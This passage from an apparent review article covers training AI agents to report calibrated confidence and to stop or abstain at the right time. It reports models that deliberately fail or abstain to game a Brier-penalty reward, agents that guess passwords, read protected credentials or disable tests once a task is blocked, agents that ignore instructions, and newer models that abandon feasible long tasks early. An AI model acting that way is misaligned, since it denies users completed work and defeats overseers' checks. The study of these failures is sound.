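| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

In general, if the true chance is p, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero when c = p. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between c and Y would instead encourage false reports. If the true chance were 0.3, reporting 0.3 would lose 0.42 on average and reporting 0 would lose only 0.30, so the agent would do best to claim that it is certain to fail.

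### Rewarding right answers and honest reports together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier penalty. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right receives p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the reward encourages both better answers and honest reports.

This reward is an average over abstention thresholds. Suppose the model reports its confidence c and an examiner then picks a threshold t at random, with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more likely. The answer counts only if c is above t, in which case it earns 1 if right and loses t/(1 − t) if wrong. On average, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one loses c², exactly as in Damani and colleagues' reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning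 for Confidence Calibration*, prove that other positive weightings of the thresholds also reward honest reports. Training with such a reward therefore prepares the model for all thresholds at once.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed at least one necessary paragraph from two thirds of the questions. They also trained a version on 15,000 math problems. For comparison, they trained models on correctness alone and asked them for their confidence afterward. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence.

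| Measure | HotpotQA: correctness only | HotpotQA: with Brier penalty | Mathematics: correctness only | Mathematics: with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Calibration error on other kinds of question | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The reward affected calibration much more than the instructions did. Telling the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before reporting its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

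Good calibration is not enough for a useful threshold, however. A model that reported 62% for every HotpotQA question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would accept all of its answers or none. Its Brier penalty would be 0.235, not much worse than the 0.21 of the model trained with that penalty. *Ranking accuracy* measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. On HotpotQA, the original model scored 54%, the model trained on correctness alone 50%, and the model trained with the Brier penalty 69%. On mathematics, the Brier-trained model scored 67%, while a separate model trained to judge the finished answers scored 78%.

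*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains this ability directly. It compares a model's confidences across a set of questions and gives higher rewards to those that let the model answer more questions at a chosen level of risk.

### When it pays to be wrong

With the Brier penalty alone, the agent in the earlier example loses 0.21 on average if it tries its best and reports 0.3, but nothing if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0. Che and colleagues warn that whenever the chance of success is below one half, such a reward encourages the agent to do slightly worse and report its lower chance of success honestly.

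Their remedy is to give correctness a weight α greater than 1. An honest agent with a chance p of success then earns αp − p(1 − p) on average, which always rises with p. With α = 1, as in Damani and colleagues' reward, an agent that reports a 0 chance of success earns 0 whether its answer is right or wrong, so it has no reason to try.

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four datasets. They also gave the penalty twice the weight of correctness, which means failing on purpose earns a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of success is below one half. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

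| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, equal weights | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty with twice the weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The double penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. It reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but made little difference on another. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which amounts to abstaining. Requiring an answer therefore doesn't stop an agent from giving up if doing so still earns more reward.

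Equal weights did little or no harm in these experiments but were risky for agents that search. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Here are the results for two of the models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

| Reward | 3B model: accuracy | 3B model: calibration error | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: calibration error |
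|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 61.1% | 0.36 |
| Equal weights | 22.3% | 0.09 | 65.2% | 0.22 |
| Correctness with three times the weight | 44.5% | 0.31 | 67.7% | 0.28 |
| Separated reward | 45.5% | 0.30 | 69.3% | 0.24 |

With equal weights, the smaller model lost half its accuracy. The larger one did well here, but its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on a set of questions unlike those in training. The smaller model's excellent calibration is misleading, because an agent can be well calibrated by correctly predicting that it will fail.

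Xuan and colleagues' separated reward gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, with the exact amount adjusted for confidence. If the adjustments for right and wrong answers are equally strong, the formula is equivalent to a Brier penalty with a correctness weight above 1. The results therefore support Che and colleagues' advice.

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) splits each run into a part where the agent works on the task and a part where it assesses its answer. The task reward trains only the first part and the confidence reward only the second, so the agent isn't rewarded for doing worse work to match a low confidence report.

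### Confidence in place of abstention

Che and colleagues tested their proposal, with a correctness weight of 2, on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had made models abstain on nearly everything. They measured coverage, the share of easy questions on which the model stated a probability above the 82% threshold. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% across three training runs, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, coverage ended at 98% and accuracy at 94%.

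These results show that requiring answers can prevent the collapse, but the researchers did not test whether a model can state its chance of success in writing. They obtained the probability from the model's internal activations with a small trained readout.

The training score also must not depend on the threshold. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave all reports below the threshold the same score. The reports moved to the threshold, and the decisions based on them were no better than before and sometimes worse.

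### What a stated confidence measures

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the confidence that existing models state in writing. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know." The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 16 points of ranking accuracy. The probabilities the models assigned to their answer tokens showed no such gap.

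The gap could appear even if the ratings were good estimates. If a model abstains whenever it estimates a low chance of being right, that estimate will predict its choice perfectly but can't predict perfectly which answers are right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, what remained still predicted the choice, with a median ranking accuracy of 64%, but predicted correctness no better than chance. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect something besides the estimated chance of being right, provided that the token probabilities capture most of what the model knows about its answer. Token probabilities are a poorer measure of that knowledge in reasoning models.

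A developer therefore shouldn't treat an existing model's stated confidence as a probability without checking it. But Kumaran did not train the models to report their confidence, and Damani and colleagues showed that training can make written reports more informative.

The choice of training target also matters. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) rewards a model for matching its confidence to its own consistency. The model answers each question ten times, labelling each answer "sure" or "unsure", and another model groups the answers by meaning. "Sure" earns the reward if at least five of the ten answers agree, and "unsure" earns it otherwise.

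This part of the reward needs no answer key, but it treats agreement as correctness. If seven of the ten answers share the same mistake, the model earns the confidence reward by being sure of it. An and Xu add a reward for right answers to discourage this. Their method beat the alternatives on all three datasets not used in training, on a combined measure of answering known questions and declining unknown ones, but some simpler methods did better on the training dataset. The two-word report also fixes the threshold during training, so a user who needs more certainty can't raise it later.

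### Updating the probability during a run

An agent that works in many steps has to revise its estimated chance of success as it learns more, and its tools can mislead it. Xuan and colleagues compared a model that answered from memory with versions trained to use tools, on questions that all of them got wrong. Search raised the average confidence in these wrong answers from 0.88 to 0.95 on Natural Questions. Running code lowered it from 0.97 to 0.87 on competition mathematics problems. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search returns pages whether or not they answer the question.

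*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained an agent to state at every step the probability that the whole run would succeed. The agent did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. After each run, training scored every stated probability against the final outcome, using variants of the Brier score. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the success rate did not drop.

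Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. About 20% of runs succeeded, but failed runs lasted longer, so only 5.7% of steps came from successful runs. The agent's average stated probability of success fell from 0.475 before training to between 0.08 and 0.16 afterward. In the first three steps of a run, the trained agents had Brier penalties of 0.137 to 0.157, while always reporting the average success rate would have given 0.161.

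The agent learned to recognize some hard tasks sooner. At the first step, ranking accuracy rose from 56% to between 64% and 70%. But ranking accuracy did not reliably improve when Hathidara compared successful and failed runs on the same task. When every run on a task ends the same way, the update moves all the reported chances of success for that task toward the shared outcome, so the agent learns about the task rather than the run. In a second environment, TextWorld, the agent got better at telling successful runs from failed ones, but only in the early steps.

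These reports could help decide at the start which tasks to hand to a person. To know when to quit, an agent also has to recognize when a run that began well is failing, and the ALFWorld agent did not get better at that.

### From a probability to a stopping rule

When an agent should stop depends on the penalty for each attempt, so even a perfect estimate of its chance of eventual success is not enough to decide. In the running example, the agent should stop when its chance of success with unlimited attempts falls to 0.24 if the penalty is 0.05, but should continue until that chance falls to 0.002 if the penalty is 0.0005.

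Whether to continue also depends on how much work remains. A single remaining attempt with a 24% chance of success is worth 0.24 − 0.05 = 0.19. After seven failures in the running example, the agent has the same 24% chance of eventual success, but continuing to thirty attempts loses 0.70 on average. The estimate also depends on when the agent plans to quit. If it always quits after seven failures, its true chance of success at that point is zero.

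In this example, the agent could instead report the chance that its next attempt will succeed and stop when that chance drops below the cost of the attempt. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) gives a more general condition for cases where a step may help only later, which is that stopping is best only if it yields at least as much reward now as at any later point. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) separates the estimate of being right from the decision to stop, which also depends on a price per token.

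A threshold is simpler to apply to a finished answer than to a run in progress. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) considers an agent that queries medical databases. Once the agent has finished, a calibrated probability that its answer is correct and the penalty for errors are enough to decide whether to withhold the answer. Stopping earlier saves computation but can discard a run whose low estimate would have risen.

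Developers can choose a threshold for early stopping by replaying recorded runs. *GainCtrl* (2026) predicts how much an agent would gain by continuing and stops it when the prediction falls below the threshold. To set this threshold, the method tries several values on the recorded runs, rejects those that reduce quality by more than an allowed amount, and picks the remaining value that uses the fewest tokens.

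An agent's chance of success can also be predicted without asking the agent to state it. *StopLoss* (2026) trains a separate monitor on the outcomes of past runs, and *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the agent's internal activations after its first interaction with the environment.

*BAGEN* (2026) ended a run as soon as the model predicted that it could not finish within its budget. Depending on the model, this saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of the tokens. If half of all runs fail and each failed run uses tokens worth 0.10 of a success, saving half of those tokens is worth 0.025 of a success per run, so early stopping is worthwhile only if it lowers the success rate by less than about 2.5 percentage points.

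## How well do present agents judge when to stop, and is training to blame?

An agent that gave up on everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of impossible tasks. A good test of stopping therefore also includes feasible tasks and counts how often the agent abandons them. Researchers published several tests of stopping in 2026, but not all do this.

### How long agents continue after the evidence is in

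*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang) tested 13 agents on more than 28,000 tasks that involve shopping on a simulated website, working in a terminal or answering questions with a search tool. On some tasks the agent should abstain, for example because the shop does not stock the product. *Timely recall* is the share of these tasks on which the agent stops as soon as it could know that it should. *Eventual recall* also counts the tasks on which it stops later but before its turns run out.

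Average timely recall was below 40% for every group of models. On the shopping tasks that called for stopping, the strongest agent stopped in time on 26.7% and within ten turns on 83.2%. Larger models mainly improved eventual recall. Luo and colleagues separately track feasible tasks that agents wrongly abandoned, which neither recall measure counts. Those errors became more common as the agents took more turns.

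In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the delay more closely by introducing faults, such as read-only source code, into the environments of 102 software repair tasks. Six of the twelve kinds of fault made the repair impossible without outside help. For each fault, they specified which observations would be enough to show that the obstacle exists. With read-only code, for instance, the agent has to see its edit refused and then either check who owns the file or fail to change the permissions.

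Eight models collected enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Kimi K2.5 reached the limit in more than 73% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never did, though they still made 10 or 11 further calls. Some of the extra calls were also dangerous. Gemini 3.5 Flash tried something like guessing a password, reading protected credentials or disabling a test in 18.0% of its runs.

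### Acting when they should decline

Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one version and decline the other, which differs in one respect, such as a missing detail or a failing tool. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The 17 models passed 45.7% of the 263 pairs on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%. Agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do, but only 59.1% of those they should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks it should decline than on those it should do.

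Much of this gap comes from strict scoring. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it didn't act but also didn't say it was declining, which counts as a failure. Counting these runs as successes would raise the figure for declining to about 78%. A silent halt leaves the user without an explanation, but it isn't a sign that the agent was too eager to act.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,036 tasks made infeasible by removing the tools that several models had all used to solve them. The prompt told agents to check feasibility first and reply "STOP" if a tool was missing. Even so, the *false continue rate*, the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent does not stop, ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. This rate leaves out feasible tasks that agents wrongly abandoned, and a second score that includes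 them does not separate them from other failures.

It is unclear how much of this is persistence. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 runs that reached a correct answer without the removed tools, and in 91% of them the agent answered directly without calling any required tool. They count 223 successes without the removed tools for GPT-5.5, the same as the number of infeasible tasks on which it failed to stop. If that count is right, GPT-5.5's false continue rate reflects a habit of answering from memory, which the prompt prohibited, at least as much as trying for too long.

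### Newer models that quit too early

Some recent models instead quit long tasks too early. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested agents on five sizes of workload. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 78.6% of the smallest tasks but only 8.1% of the largest. When it submitted an unsuccessful answer on the largest tasks, it typically had 96% of its allowance left. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one of these tasks after finishing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls.

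GPT-5.6 Sol therefore continues too long after a fault blocks a repair and also abandons long tasks it has room to continue. A general tendency to persist would not produce both errors. None of these tests includes the newer GPT-6 Astra, which did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests of hopeless tasks.

### Could the prompt be responsible?

Several papers blame training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute persistence to training agents to complete tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, suspect reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require code changes. Neither paper compares models trained in different ways. Other explanations are that the prompt demands completion, that the surrounding software encourages it, or that the agent does not recognize the obstacle.

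Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but the five models tested changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers then varied the prompt for two models. They also tried two of the prompts on code with an incomplete or incorrect fix, where the agent should make a change. The table shows how often the agents left the code alone.

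| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6, bug fixed | Sonnet 4.6, bug remains | GPT-5.4 mini, bug fixed | GPT-5.4 mini, bug remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | not tested | 36.5% | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | not tested | 47.5% | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% | 93.6% |

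Changing the wording raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct abstention from 36.5% to 88.5%. But the last prompt also made both models more likely to leave broken code as it was, so it made them more passive without making them better at telling fixed code from broken code. Even with only the bug report, both models left the code alone more often when the bug remained than when it had been fixed. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, but a simple bias toward action would not explain why the agents left so much broken code untouched.

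Written rules can also improve timing. CONVOLVE, a method from Luo and colleagues, condenses lessons from 20 shopping runs into a playbook of stopping rules and adds it to the agent's prompt. Without retraining, timely recall rose from 26.7% to 57.4%, and recall within ten turns rose from 83.2% to 100%. Playbooks based on smaller models' runs also helped larger models. These figures alone do not show that the agent became better at judging when to abstain, because an agent that abstained on every task would also score 100%.

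An earlier paper, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025), tested instructions to quit on 12 models in 144 simulated tasks with vague and potentially risky requests. In one task, the agent had to send a user's Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. Telling agents they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit when they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

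The loss of helpfulness was small partly because of how it was scored. A justified decision to quit and ask for clarification earned 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, and the agents' average helpfulness without the instruction was only about 1, so quitting could raise both scores. Agents do lose helpfulness points for quitting a simple, safe task, but the benchmark consists of deliberately risky cases, so it provides little evidence of how often the instruction would make agents abandon ordinary work.

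### Could the surrounding software be responsible?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also gave their agents a tool that ends the run and sends a human a request for help. The results below are for faults that needed outside help.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that gathered enough evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average tool calls after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
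| Runs that reached the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The agents could already stop without this tool by submitting their work marked as unverified, so the lack of a way to stop can't explain their persistence. The tool came with instructions to use it for persistent faults, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

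The effect also depended on the model. The share of runs that reached the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, while Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 19.7% of runs. With the tool, agents also gave up in ten runs on temporary faults that would have cleared after another attempt. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on faults it could recover from or work around fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

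Dividing the work between two models can also reduce false continuation. Cheng and colleagues had one model plan the task and another carry it out. They say this reduced the average false continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%, but those figures compare DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone with a pair in which GPT-5.5 did the planning. GPT-5.5 alone continued on only 23.5% of infeasible tasks, so much of the improvement may come from adding a better model. Other pairs provide stronger evidence that dividing the work helps.

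| Planner | Executor | Planner alone | Executor alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 54.6% | 23.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 23.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 24.3% | 2.6% |

A pair has two chances to stop. If Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-OSS-120B missed infeasible tasks independently, both would miss 14% of them. The pair continued on only 2.6%, so planning before acting probably helped as well. But the researchers ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, where a planner that rejected every task would have done even better.

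Evidence from running models in other agent software, or harnesses, is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in *SkillHorizon* changed substantially when it did the same tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But in *AgentAbstain*, closed-source models declined 62.4% of the tasks they should have declined, compared with 53.1% for open-weight models, which ran in a different harness, and the gap did not disappear when Liu, Zhang and colleagues swapped the harnesses of four models.

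### Do agents fail to recognize the obstacle?

An agent may also continue because it has not understood that the task is hopeless. The finding that 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence does not rule this out, because a program only searched each run for the required commands and error messages, and an agent can receive an error message without understanding what it implies. *AgentAbstain* includes tasks whose obstacles appear only while the agent is working. In 74% of the failures to decline these tasks, the agent had already received the relevant tool output, but it may not have understood why the output mattered.

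Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, separated recognition from action. They gave GPT-5.5 64 terminal tasks with an obstacle, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. They distinguish three abilities:

- *Knowing* means recognizing whether the task is feasible.
- *Acting* means abandoning a blocked task for the right reason, without inventing a result.
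- *Holding* means keeping a correct judgment, or correcting a wrong one, when someone asks the agent to reconsider.

GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle on 84.4% of the tasks but acted correctly on only 40.6%, so it had recognized the obstacle in 28 of its 38 failures. In some of those failures, the agent may have tried to abandon the task but not in the prescribed way. The study scores feasible tasks separately, including how often the agent wrongly abandons them.

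Recognition mattered more in the experiment with bugs that were already fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues used a language model to label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. When given only the bug report, the agent had recognized that the bug was already fixed in 25.7% of the runs where it made needless changes, compared with 90.8% of those where it left the code alone.

When the prompt told the agent to reproduce the bug first, recognition rose from 68.0% to 79.5% of runs, but correct abstention was almost unchanged at 65.5%. When the prompt also said what to do if the bug was gone, recognition was 81.0% and correct abstention rose to 80.5%.

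Reminding some agents of the evidence helps them act on it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a monitor that detected telling combinations of errors and prompted Qwen3-Coder-30B to review what work remained possible. On new tasks, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of blocked runs with the monitor, up from 16.3% without it. Its success rate on tasks without faults barely changed (50.3% without the monitor, 49.0% with it), so the reminder did not simply make the agent give up more often.

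### Better stopping without retraining

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues searched automatically for prompts and control software that would make GPT-5.5 act on what it recognized. When they selected only for correct abstention, the share of blocked terminal tasks that the agent handled correctly rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. But they measured this improvement on the same tasks that the search had used to choose the software.

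The gain disappeared on customer-service tasks that the search had not used. The agent still handled 25.0% of blocked tasks correctly, but its success rate on feasible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A separate search also rewarded solving feasible tasks. The agent it produced kept the 59.4% success rate on those tasks and handled 31.3% of blocked tasks correctly. That improvement is only two more blocked tasks out of 32, so it could be chance.

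The researchers tested holding with the software from this second search. On customer-service tasks, one neutral request to reconsider led the agent to correct 57.9% of its wrong judgments about feasibility and reverse only 2.5% of its correct ones. A second look can therefore help, although the researchers had used these same tasks to choose the software.

### Why a successful prompt does not clear training

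These experiments show that agents can often stop better without any change to their weights, but they don't show where the original habit came from. Suppose an agent quits 20% of hopeless tasks under an ordinary prompt and 70% when told to stop if it is blocked. Before reinforcement learning, it might have quit 60% under the ordinary prompt, in which case training caused most of the problem. The results would be the same if it had already quit only 20%, in which case training did not change the habit.

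A prompt's failure does not prove that training is to blame either. The agents Cheng and colleagues tested may have ignored the instruction to stop because they had learned to complete tasks, or because they did not notice which tool was missing.

Comparisons between released models have a similar weakness. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that newer Claude models were 13 percentage points better at declining tasks than older ones, and newer Gemini models were 22 points better. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at tasks they should do but worse at declining. Greater capability evidently does not fix the problem by itself. But successive models differ in their data, size, training methods and rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

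Training examples can change when an agent stops. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, agents that learned from the shortest example runs quit too early. Those that learned from the longest runs kept working on tasks they had already solved, but they also got better at recovering from errors. However, these agents learned by imitation, not from rewards.

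Researchers have to train copies of the same model on the same tasks with different rewards, then test them with the same prompt and software, to isolate the effect of a reward. Zhang, Che and Lamb and their colleagues made such comparisons in the experiments described earlier and found that rewards can greatly change how often a model abstains and how well it works within a budget.

Song and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether training for success alone teaches models to persist when they should stop. Training on solvable problems made their models refuse far fewer unanswerable questions. But those models were small and answered without using tools. No one has published an equivalent comparison for the large agents in the 2026 tests, so the claim that their rewards taught them to persist is plausible but untested.
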